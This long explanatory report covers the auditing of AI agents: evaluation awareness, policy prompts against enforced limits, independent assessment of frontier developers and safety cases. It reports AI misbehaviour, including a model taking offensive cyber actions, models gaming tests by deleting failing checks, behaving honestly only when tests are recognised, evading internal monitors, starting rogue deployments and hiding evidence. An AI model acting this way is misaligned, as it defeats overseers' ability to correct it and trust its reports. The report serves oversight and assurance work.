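In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from tests and which came from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that given one test transcript and one real one, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83 percent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human baseline was 0.92. Both people and models did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats.

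The models in that study are now well over a year old, and newer ones are probably better at this. But the study measured recognition when the models were asked. It did not show that they notice unprompted and then change their behavior.

In Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents the mistake was the reverse, because the instructions told the models that they were in a simulation when their actions were real. That does not seem to fully explain what they did. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That seems reasonable, but it is a judgment about how results carry over from one setting to another, and inferring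 much about ordinary use from a clean test result requires the same kind of judgment.

An assessor can reduce the problem by sampling records of real work, where there was no test for the agent to recognise. For the billing agent, that means checking last month's refunds as well as sending it scripted requests.

### The same policy and two models

A company that finds bad behaviour in testing will often respond by adding a rule to the model's instructions. Barbieri, Vaz de Meneses and colleagues (2026), in *SOCpilot*, tested how well that works in a security operations centre, the team that responds to cyberattacks on an organisation. (The abbreviation SOC is the same as in SOC 2, but the two are unrelated.)

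The researchers took 200 real incidents from one financial-sector centre and asked two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, to propose a response to each. The models chose from five actions, including collecting evidence, isolating a computer from the network and restoring it to service. The centre's policy required approval for isolation and restoration. The models only drafted plans for a human analyst and could not carry out any actions.

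The researchers then added the same policy text to both models' prompts. With this addition, Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke the rules much more often, while GPT-5.2 broke them slightly less often. The paper reports these changes as 1.12 and 0.14 on a standard scale for comparing proportions. For illustration, a change of 1.12 is as large as a rise from 50 to 95 percent, and 0.14 is as large as a fall from 50 to 43 percent.

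An auditor who inspected the prompts would have found the same accurate policy text in both. That text would have been good evidence of what the centre wanted but poor evidence of what either model did.

Barbieri and colleagues also built a checker out of ordinary software. It compared each plan with the rules and removed any action that needed approval but had none on record. It removed 466 actions without reducing how many of the human analysts' recorded tasks the plans covered. The violation rate stayed between 87.0 and 87.5 percent across three reruns of the experiment.

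The researchers decided against using a second language model as the checker because its answers could vary too. Their software gives the same result for the same plan and records which rule each action broke. An auditor could test it much as they would test the billing agent's refund limit.

The result is narrower than a reader might assume from the number 466. The 200 incidents triggered only the two approval rules, not the rules on mandatory containment or on preserving evidence before recovery. The analysts' recorded tasks also appear to include no restorations, in which case removing restorations from the plans could not have lowered the coverage score. The checker judges only whether an action has approval, so a plan to isolate the wrong computer would pass if somebody had approved it.

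Removing an action can also do harm. Deleting "isolate this computer" from the plan may be the wrong choice if an attacker is still active and the approval is late. The researchers included an alternative mode that refers the action to a person, which most companies would probably want.

### One sentence about SOC 2

Instructions worked much better in a second experiment. *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026), a study from the compliance vendor Vanta, asked three Claude models to write four kinds of software, including a login service and a program that accepts uploaded files with personal data. Each model did every task twice, once from a plain description and once with an added sentence saying the data was sensitive and the work was subject to SOC 2. The study scored all 24 programs against checklists based on the SOC 2 criteria.

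Without the extra sentence, the programs met between 47 and 88 percent of the items. The models usually included protections that programmers normally build into such code, such as scrambling stored passwords. They often left out protections that need a separate step, such as a rule for deleting old data. Some of the code was also dangerous. One program had an endpoint that returned every stored name and email address.

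With the extra sentence, scores rose to between 86 and 100 percent and the insecure constructions disappeared. A few things were still missing, including support for two-factor login, and the study concluded that a developer has to ask for those explicitly.

These percentages are not audit results. SOC 2 has no official checklist for code, so the study used its own. Vanta sells products for this market. Each model wrote each program only once per condition, and the study examined the code without running it. The gap between the two conditions is large enough that it is probably real, but small differences between the models mean little.

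The study's automated scorer shows that counting failures by machine can be unreliable. It searched the code for telltale patterns, and 27 of its 216 judgments differed from those of a more careful reading. In most of these cases the scorer was too harsh, but it also passed a database that would discard its data when shut down outside production. It missed the dangerous setting because the code set it through a condition instead of as a fixed value.

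A one-sentence instruction improved results on every task in the Vanta study, but a whole policy made one of the two SOCpilot models perform worse. The experiments don't show whether instructions work in general, so a company has to measure an instruction's effect on its own model and task, and measure it again when either changes.

### What an enforced limit can and cannot do

An enforced limit is stronger evidence because it acts on the model's output, so it applies whether the model misread the policy, followed a hidden instruction or recognised a test. Testing a single instance is therefore often enough, and the result still holds if the model changes, as long as the surrounding software stays the same.

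However, an assessor should check that the limit exists by trying to break it, rather than accepting a diagram or a sentence in the prompt as evidence. In the misconfigured exercises, everyone seems to have relied on a restriction that the models had been told about but that was missing.

A limit that permits named actions and blocks everything else is safer than one that lists prohibited actions, because it also blocks actions that nobody thought of. Anthropic's instructions listed prohibited actions, and form submissions were not on the list. Software that blocked only the listed actions would also have allowed form submissions. A safer limit for an agent that browses random web pages might let it read any page but submit forms only on sites that the company owns.

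Such a rule would have stopped the false tip, but it would be much less help to a company whose agent has to submit forms as part of its job. Suppose a clinic uses an agent to file insurance claims on an insurer's website. Software can restrict the agent to that website, require certain fields and cap the amount, but it usually can't verify that the treatment took place. It could compare the claim with the clinic's appointment records, which would catch an invented visit but not a real one that the agent described as longer or more complicated than it was.

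A human approval step reduces some of the remaining risk if the approver has the facts and the time to check them. A clinic employee who approves 400 claims a day is unlikely to notice one that exaggerates a visit.

Anthropic's suspension of live internet access in its evaluations is about as strong as an enforced limit can be, and an assessor could verify it quickly. But it also makes the evaluations less like real use, because customers still run Claude in browsers with access to live websites. Until Anthropic restores access, its evaluations will provide less evidence of what Claude does with forms on real websites.

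## Independent assessment of frontier AI developers

The Claude models in those incidents were working for Anthropic, so a customer's auditor would have had no reason to look at them. The same is true of much of the work at a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable models. Its models work inside the company for months before anyone can buy them, and some never go on sale. In September 2026, six American companies promised the White House to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. They have not settled what the outsiders should test or who is qualified to do it.

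### Before a model has customers

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. The model already runs code and uses tools during these attempts, and deleting a failing test may earn it the same score as fixing the program. The developer saves copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and releases only a late one.

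Suppose an early checkpoint of the billing agent's model often faked its results. The developer then changed the scoring, and the final checkpoint passes every honesty test. Training may have stopped the faking, or it may have taught the model to behave honestly only when a task looks like a test. An assessor who receives only the final checkpoint can't easily tell which. The training transcripts might not be conclusive either, but they would show whether the faking stopped everywhere or only on tasks that resembled the tests.

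Developers also use their own agents to write code and run experiments, often with models they have not released. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks arise from this internal use. A model might start a "rogue deployment", running outside the company's control, or tamper with the training of its successor. Apollo adds that when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, this year, tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do this kind of work itself, but its point about timing seems right.

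In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR made a first attempt to assess internal use of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the "means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments, but not to make them highly robust. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. Accountants have no published criteria for reaching a conclusion of this kind.

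Other parts of the work are closer to an ordinary audit. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. An accountant with a complete list of training runs and the monitor's settings could have found the gap in coverage, but finding the evasions required people who know how agents behave. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to every reinforcement learning run of its most capable models.

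### METR's two-step assessment

On October 14, 2026, METR published a general approach to assessing developers. The assessor first surveys serious misbehaviour in training, evaluation and internal use, then judges whether that record understates the risk. To do this, METR asks for transcripts of what the models did, access to checkpoints, and figures on how much computing was involved.

The second step matters because a developer with poor monitoring would otherwise look safer than one with good monitoring. Suppose a developer's agents ran ten million tasks in a quarter, and its monitor found 12 serious incidents. Judging by the computing figures, two million tasks left no transcript. The assessor plants 40 bad transcripts among the rest, and the monitor catches 30. If it catches real incidents at the same rate, there were probably about 16 serious incidents in the eight million recorded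 tasks, and about 20 in all ten million if the unrecorded tasks were similar.

Both assumptions are optimistic. The planted cases contain only misbehaviour that the assessor thought of, and transcripts could be missing because an agent disabled the logging. METR warned in another October post that AI systems could cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and recommended that developers protect their monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure. Checkpoints help with the first assumption because the assessor can test an earlier version of the model in new situations.

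The assessment produces a reasoned judgement about risk and has no pass mark. Two competent teams could agree on the 12 incidents but disagree about how much worse the next model might be.

### The pilot at Anthropic

Anthropic has gone furthest in allowing this. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), released a day after METR published its approach, Anthropic said it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk-assessment staff, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

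Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's publications. Anthropic can still require redactions in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. METR may tell readers whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

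The earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not, and it redacted nothing.

The first major publication after the new access began was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which gives outside readers more reason to want to see it.

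ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that METR found Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier, while the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for a slowdown. This is modest evidence that METR will publish results that are inconvenient for Anthropic. But the assessment concerned the speed of research, and METR does not seem to have published a full survey of misbehaviour at Anthropic under the new terms.

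A SOC 2 accountant works with less access to the company and more support from the profession:

| | SOC 2 examination | METR's work at a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Controls over a service the company sells | Models in training, unreleased models and internal agents |
| Criteria | The AICPA's criteria, applied to the company's own promises | No settled criteria; the evaluator's judgement |
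| Records | Management's description, settings, and samples from lists the company supplies | Transcripts, checkpoints, computing figures and conversations with staff |
| If the company withholds evidence | The accountant can qualify the opinion or decline to give one | The evaluator can disclose the effect of redactions |
| Readers | Customers and other specified parties | The public, after redactions |
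| Check on the assessor | Peer review by other accountants | No equivalent body |

A SOC 2 client would have little reason to let its accountant read internal messages for weeks, because the accountant doesn't need them to test whether a manager approved a refund. An evaluator judging whether an AI developer's training process rewards deception may need access to almost any of the developer's internal information.

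That access also creates security risks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its credentials for using public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An evaluator with access to a developer's unreleased models would be a more attractive target.

Outside assessment also faces a circular problem, described in the LessWrong essay *we need 3rd party training run assessments*. Developers have little reason to open their training runs to outsiders who lack proven methods, and outsiders can't develop those methods without seeing training runs. The essay suggests gradually deepening access, starting with intermediate checkpoints alone and moving on to training data. Developers' own measurements could help too. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring the company's models during training and internal use, testing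 them on fixed scenarios, and running adversarial audits. An outside assessor could start by checking whether those measurements work as described.

### The White House accord

METR's arrangement depends on one company's consent. The White House accord of September 29, 2026 extends outside assessment to six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company is to have an internal team that monitors risks, internal controls that address them, outside auditors or evaluators who assess whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that oversees the findings and the response.

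The September text had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company is to form its monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting.

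On this timetable, the companies will hire their auditors at least a month before the standards have to exist. Each company also sets its own standards, so an auditor could confirm that the company met them without judging whether they were strict enough, much as a SOC 2 accountant tests a vendor against the vendor's own promises. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

Basu (2026) sums up the accord's terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That was a fair description in September, when the companies had not promised to hire anyone by a set date. The accord could become stronger, since the White House is considering whether to turn it into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

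### Who qualifies as an assessor

Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, objects in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion essay for Fortune, that the accord also does not define who may conduct the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai, 2026). Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped to design the controls, agree on a narrow scope and publish a favourable report.

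Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, published methods and independent review of assessors' work. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the essay discloses, and such rules would probably favour established audit firms. But she thinks that neither technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, nor assurance professionals, who understand controls and evidence, are qualified by their background alone to assess every aspect of an AI system.

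None of the December commitments, at least as Stan lists them, concerns an auditor's qualifications, so they do not address her point. The closest a developer came to addressing it was in October, before her essay, when Anthropic wrote that evaluators need expertise in frontier models, including how evaluations can go wrong. Anthropic also wrote that they need independence, which rules out holding equity in the company they evaluate. These conditions are sensible, but Anthropic wrote them and decides who meets them.

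Anthropic's choice of Accenture shows why a detailed rule would help. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announces that Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will test models and safeguards from inside Anthropic. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so a report that discouraged its clients from using a leading model could cost it sales. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that there is no settled way to fund them.

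### What legislators and the UK have proposed

Governments could write the missing rules. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the US advocacy group the Center for Democracy and Technology, covers state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans. The Center cautions that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know remain "notoriously difficult" to build, and that people disagree about which risks matter most.

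American lawmakers have taken at least three approaches to independent assessment. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, relies on disclosure. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must report the extent to which third-party evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks. The law does not accredit evaluators or give them a right of access, so a developer could comply by reporting that none took part.

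Another California bill from 2025, SB 813, proposed that the state attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI systems. The attorney general would first review, among other things, how each organisation would stay independent of the industry, and the organisations would report to the state annually. Certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits over injuries. This would give developers a reason to grant access that no one could otherwise compel, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

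The VET AI Act, first introduced in Congress in 2024, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary guidelines for assessments by unaffiliated third parties. An advisory committee would recommend criteria for certifying the assessors. Of the three, the bill comes closest to what Desai wants, but developers could ignore the guidelines.

The UK government took a similar voluntary route in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). The department counted 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, which was worth about £1.01 billion in 2024, though specialist third-party firms made up a relatively small part of it. It planned to develop the assurance profession before accrediting it, starting with a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills assessors need. It also planned guidance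 on what information companies should share with assessors, but did not plan to give assessors a legal right to that information. The government that published the roadmap has since left office, so its successor may not follow the plan.

None of these would give an assessor the legal right to enter and inspect that bank examiners have. Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent when he committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. The comparison holds for where the evaluators work but not for their authority, because Anthropic can ask METR to leave.

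### Should accountants' rules apply?

Accountants may not audit their own work or a company in which they own shares, and the rules also restrict close family ties to the client's senior staff. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR would probably fail to meet these standards. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also considers METR too small to be a real check on Anthropic.

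The best argument for strict independence rules is that nobody can see bias directly. An evaluator may sincerely believe a friend's explanation of an alarming transcript. Readers can't check that explanation, particularly when the developer has redacted the transcript, so they need some assurance about the evaluator. Rules on ownership, fees and relationships are crude, but an outsider can verify that an evaluator followed them.

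Few people understand frontier training well enough to assess it, and many of them have worked at a developer or know people who do. A strict rule on social ties could therefore leave the work to independent assessors who lack the expertise to spot problems. In accounting, independence rules and peer review did not prevent the template SOC 2 reports that worry the profession. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

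Quality review is even harder to transfer. A peer reviewer compares an accountant's file with a professional standard, and no such standard exists for judging whether a model might escape its developer's control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because developers don't yet make structured claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to game it. Cotra would rather see the evidence made public so that researchers can argue over it and standards can develop.

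Publishing the evidence would reduce the need to trust any one evaluator, but Anthropic's November redactions suggest a limit to what developers will publish voluntarily. Independence matters most for the evidence that stays secret. Evaluators could follow the independence rules for financial auditors now with little difficulty. They would hold no equity in the developer, accept no fee that depends on the result, and test no controls they helped design, and any other business they do with the developer would be publicly disclosed. Public companies in the United States must also announce when they change auditors and disclose certain disagreements with them. A developer could promise the same for its evaluators, which would make it harder to dismiss a critical one quietly.

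Disclosure and recusal are probably better responses to social ties than a ban. In place of peer review, a second team from another organisation could read the same unredacted evidence and write its own conclusion before seeing the first team's. If the two teams disagreed about how dangerous a model was, readers would learn how much of the assessment rested on judgement, even without seeing the transcripts.

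## A safety case built partly from audit evidence

Cotra objected to talk of "auditing" AI developers because they do not make structured claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute. Operators of reactors, railways and military aircraft have made such claims for decades, in documents called safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The billing company could write one for its agent, and some of the evidence would come from audits it already pays for.

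### Origins and parts

Regulators of energy, petrochemicals and transport traditionally set design rules and checked that companies followed them. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules gave companies little reason to assess the safety of their own systems comprehensively, as Buhl, Sett and colleagues recount in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). European regulators then made developers and operators responsible for arguing that their systems were acceptably safe, according to Kelly's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (2003).

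In nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, a regulator may have to approve the safety case before a company can build or run a facility. The UK Ministry of Defence requires one for all equipment it acquires. *Introduction to Safety Case Presentation*, a set of training slides, quotes UK nuclear guidance under which the main purpose of a safety case is to give the operator the information it needs to manage the facility safely, rather than to obtain approval.

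A safety case has six main parts:

- The top claim is the conclusion the company wants readers to accept, such as "fewer than 1 percent of the agent's refunds are wrong".
- The context fixes where the claim holds, including the model version, the tools, the users and the end date.
- Sub-claims are the smaller statements on which the top claim depends, such as "the agent can open only the signed-in patient's account".
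- The argument explains why the sub-claims together are enough.
- The evidence for a sub-claim may be a test result, a log, a setting or an auditor's report.
- Stated doubts, which specialists call defeaters, are reasons the argument might be wrong. The company answers each one or admits that it can't.

An accountant's SOC 2 opinion is about controls, while a safety case draws a conclusion about harm, a difference Buhl and colleagues insist on. A developer who says only "We tested the system with the best available techniques" has described a process and has not yet argued that the system is safe enough.

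### AI safety cases since 2024

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments that advanced AI is safe into four kinds. A developer might argue that its system cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside measures would prevent one, or that the system is trustworthy though it could do harm. For much more powerful systems, the developer might defer to credible AI advisers. The first three also apply to the billing agent. It has no access to medical notes, the refund tool stops it from paying $600 at once, and the company has to trust its judgment on a $150 refund. Audit evidence mostly supports the first two kinds of argument.

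In November 2024, the UK AI Security Institute published *Safety case template for frontier AI*, by Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, which sets out how to argue that a model cannot carry out dangerous cyberattacks. The institute has acknowledged that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system. The open problems it lists include how to specify the top claim and how to quantify confidence in an argument.

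In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of it by outside specialists. The reviewers praised its clarity but could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or had written it only as research.

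Most developers had not gone this far. Twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Such a policy covers all of a company's frontier models, whereas a safety case covers one system and must also explain why following the policy makes that system safe enough.

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, writing that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new capabilities make AI harder to analyse than aircraft or reactors. According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on a Chinese financial news site, the guidelines have another team member write a dissent report that looks for flaws in the argument, and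 let each senior reviewer veto the run. Auditors are to get enough access to check the argument. OpenAI is still putting these guidelines into practice.

Governments have asked for some parts of a safety case. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose AI, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that providers still decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and need not disclose these as decisions. The UK Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the country's framework, including undefined thresholds for acceptable risk, no independent verification of safety claims and no evidence of safety before release.

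Formal standards are further off. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the AI Security Institute proposes to work with companies to develop best practice that could later inform technical standards, and says it does not seek to mandate anything. All this work concerns the most capable models, so a company that rents a model to answer billing questions would have to adapt the idea on its own.

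### A small case for the billing agent

Suppose the billing company serves 200 clinics. Its agent has 40,000 conversations a month and pays 4,000 refunds, which average $60. The company makes this top claim:

"Over the next six months, fewer than 1 percent of the refunds the agent pays will be wrong, and fewer than one conversation in 100,000 will disclose a patient's information to someone not entitled to it."

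At these volumes, the claim allows for almost 40 wrong refunds a month, worth about $2,400, and two disclosures in six months. A clinic may consider two disclosures too many, and it can object before it signs because the company has stated the rate.

The context names the model version, the agent's instructions and tools, and the users, who are patients signed in through a clinic's website. It also lists what the case leaves out. The company does not claim that the agent pays every refund it should, or that the person using a patient's password is the patient. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) would probably class the top claim as constraint-based, because it holds only under specific conditions.

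The company then lists the sub-claims and the evidence for each:

| Sub-claim | Audit evidence that can support it | What else the case needs |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: every user signs in, and the agent has its own account | SOC 2, PCI DSS and HIPAA records of accounts and credentials | Little |
| Reach: the agent can open only the signed-in patient's account and cannot obtain card numbers | SOC 2 and HIPAA access tests; PCI DSS tests of the card systems | A check for other people's information inside an account |
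| Logging: the company can trace every refund and every read | PCI DSS log tests; HIPAA activity records; SOC 2 samples | Links from each action to its conversation |
| Approval: a person approves every refund above $200 | A SOC 2 Type 2 sample | Evidence that approvers sometimes refuse |
| Change control: nobody changes the model, instructions or tools without approval | SOC 2 and PCI DSS change records | A way to detect changes by the AI developer |
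| Accuracy: fewer than 1 percent of refunds are wrong | None, unless the company promised this under SOC 2 | Monthly review of real refunds |
| Resistance: dishonest users and hidden instructions rarely succeed | PCI DSS penetration tests, if the testers attacked the agent | Regular attack tests on the deployed agent |
| Continuity: next month's behaviour will resemble last month's | Change records give partial support | An argument about the model and its users |

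The safety case should claim no more than the audit evidence supports. If an auditor samples 25 large refunds and finds an approval for each, approvals could still be missing on as many as 11 percent of all large refunds, so the sample does not prove the sub-claim that a person approved every one. The company could strengthen this sub-claim by having the refund tool reject any large refund without a recorded approval. The top claim is also about the next six months, but a SOC 2 report that ends in June covers only the period before then. The company therefore has to assume that its controls will keep working, and say how it would notice if they stopped.

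If the report carves out the AI developer, the safety case has to assume that the developer's controls work. The company should state this assumption, because a reader who sees only "SOC 2: clean" beside a sub-claim may think someone tested those controls.

To check accuracy, an experienced biller reviews 300 randomly chosen refunds a month. Suppose she finds nine errors among 1,800 refunds over six months. The measured error rate is 0.5 percent, and with 95 percent confidence the true rate is below 0.9 percent, which supports the claim. If the company changed the model after four months, however, only 600 of those refunds come from the new version. With three errors among them, the measured rate is still 0.5 percent, but the upper bound is about 1.3 percent, so the company does not yet have enough evidence to support the claim for the version its patients are using.

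Attack tests support a narrower claim than companies may want. Barrett and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's test results gave moderate support for the claim that the model did badly at the tasks tested, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in deployment. The billing company's attack tests would have the same limitation.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues more generally against relying on tests alone, because nobody can list an agent's possible failures in advance. It cites a benchmark on which none of 16 popular agents scored above 60 percent for safety.

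Barrett and colleagues also argue that no developer should justify a high-stakes deployment with product tests alone. Aviation and nuclear power require evidence about the organisation and its processes as well, because a good test result means less if the company can't control what it deploys afterwards. SOC 2 and PCI DSS assessors already collect much of this process evidence. For the billing agent, change records connect the version that passed the tests to the version that patients use.

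### What a cap can bound

The $200 limit does not by itself cap the company's total losses. An attacker who persuaded the agent to pay 500 refunds in one night could take $100,000. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes after faulty code sent over four million orders to the market. The loss averaged roughly $115 an order, so a $200 limit per order might not have helped. Barrett and colleagues use the incident to challenge Google DeepMind's premise that an AI would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm.

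Suppose the refund service also rejects any payment that would take one clinic above $400 in a day or the whole company above $15,000. Ordinary refunds total about $8,000 a day, so the company would rarely reach its limit. The worst possible loss is then:

maximum loss = daily limit × days until someone stops the agent

If staff check the total every morning and would stop a runaway agent within two days, the company can lose at most $30,000. A clinic that checks its own refunds once a week can lose at most $2,800. These figures hold even if every refund is wrong, but they depend on the limits working, nobody changing them, and staff doing the checks. An auditor can test all three by ordinary methods.

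The company still needs to measure accuracy, because the cap allows far larger losses than the company would want on a normal day. At a 1 percent error rate, wrong refunds cost about $80 a day. The cap limits the damage if that estimate is badly wrong.

No similar limit exists for disclosures. Software can restrict how many accounts the agent opens, which would limit how many patients one attack affects, but it can't limit the harm to each patient. A single disclosure from one account could tell a violent former husband where a patient receives treatment. The company couldn't undo that disclosure, although it can sometimes recover a wrongly paid $200.

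The company therefore has to argue that disclosures are very unlikely, and an enforced limit makes this much easier. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000 without such a limit, reviewers would need to read about 300,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no disclosures. Once software ties each conversation to one account, the agent can reveal another patient's information only if that account already contains it, as can happen when a father pays for his adult daughter's treatment and both appear on his bill.

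If 2 percent of conversations involve such shared accounts, reviewers could concentrate on those and would need about 6,000 clean ones. At 800 a month, collecting them would still take seven and a half months, which is longer than the case is valid. The company would do better to have the software separate shared accounts by patient, so that the father sees the amount he owes but not the treatment.

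Some doubts would remain, because a clinic might scan one patient's letter into another's account, or an engineer might give the agent an email tool that can send a bill to the wrong address. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers make their own list of ways a system could cause harm and then compare it with the developer's. A clinic's office manager would probably think of the misfiled letter sooner than an engineer would.

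### The nearest existing practices

PCI DSS's customized approach, in which a company meets a fixed objective with a control of its own design, already requires a written argument. The main difference from a safety case is that PCI SSC sets the objective and the company can't lower it, whereas a company usually writes the top claim of its own safety case. The billing company could therefore quietly replace "1 percent" with "5 percent". The customized approach also concerns card security, so even a perfect controls matrix would not show how often the agent pays the wrong patient.

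Bank validation comes closer to supporting the accuracy sub-claim, because validators compare a model's outputs with actual outcomes and can challenge its developers effectively. But a validator may report an error rate and a list of weaknesses without explaining why the whole system is safe enough. In a safety case, the bank would have to compare the 3 percent error rate on card disputes with a limit it set beforehand, and explain what happens to the customers in that 3 percent. A company that combined PCI DSS's explicit argument with a bank's measured outcomes would have most of a safety case.

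### What a standard would have to add

An accountant could examine the billing company's case only if there were suitable criteria for its behavioural claims. "Wrong refund" would need to be specified in the same way as a SOC 2 commitment about refunds, including a method for deciding unclear cases. In the earlier card-dispute example, two experienced analysts disagreed on 48 of 400 cases, or 12 percent. When experts disagree that often, a 1 percent limit on errors means little until the standard specifies how to count the cases they disagree on.

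The standard would also need pass thresholds, with a confidence level for each. It shouldn't use a single average, which would treat a $20 overpayment and a disclosed HIV test as equal errors. Clinics could reasonably negotiate the refund threshold, since they bear the loss. Disclosures harm patients, who are not party to the contract, so the standard should set a minimum threshold for disclosures. Where its drafters can't agree on a number, they could at least require companies to publish their own. Martino Lena proposes something similar for frontier developers, a public taxonomy that would reveal their safety choices without dictating them.

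The company should have to repeat the relevant tests after a model change before relying on the old results. Edits to the agent's instructions, new tools, new kinds of user and serious incidents should also trigger new tests. Barrett and colleagues wanted Google DeepMind's case to include a justified period of validity and a statement of what behaviour would invalidate it.

A standard could also make the agent's authority depend on the evidence. After a model change, the billing company might lower the refund limit to $50 until its biller had reviewed enough refunds. If the error rate stayed at 0.5 percent, she would need to review about 1,200 to show that the true rate was below 1 percent. That would take her four months at her usual pace, but the company could pay for extra reviewers and finish within the first month. In the meantime, the lower limit would keep each mistake small.

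Finally, a standard would need rules for when a company can rely on the AI developer's evidence. The billing company might want to cite the developer's tests of resistance to hidden instructions, but it should be able to do so only if the developer identifies the exact model version, the safeguards and tools in use, the date, and the number of failures. Even then, the tests would support a claim about the model in general, so the company would have to repeat some of them on its own agent.

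Developers will withhold some evidence for security or commercial reasons. Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers disclose that this evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, let trusted reviewers see it. If no reviewer working for the clinics can see the evidence, the billing company should write its safety case without it. The company would then assume that an attacker can fully control the model, as a PCI DSS assessor does when deciding scope, and rely more on enforced limits.

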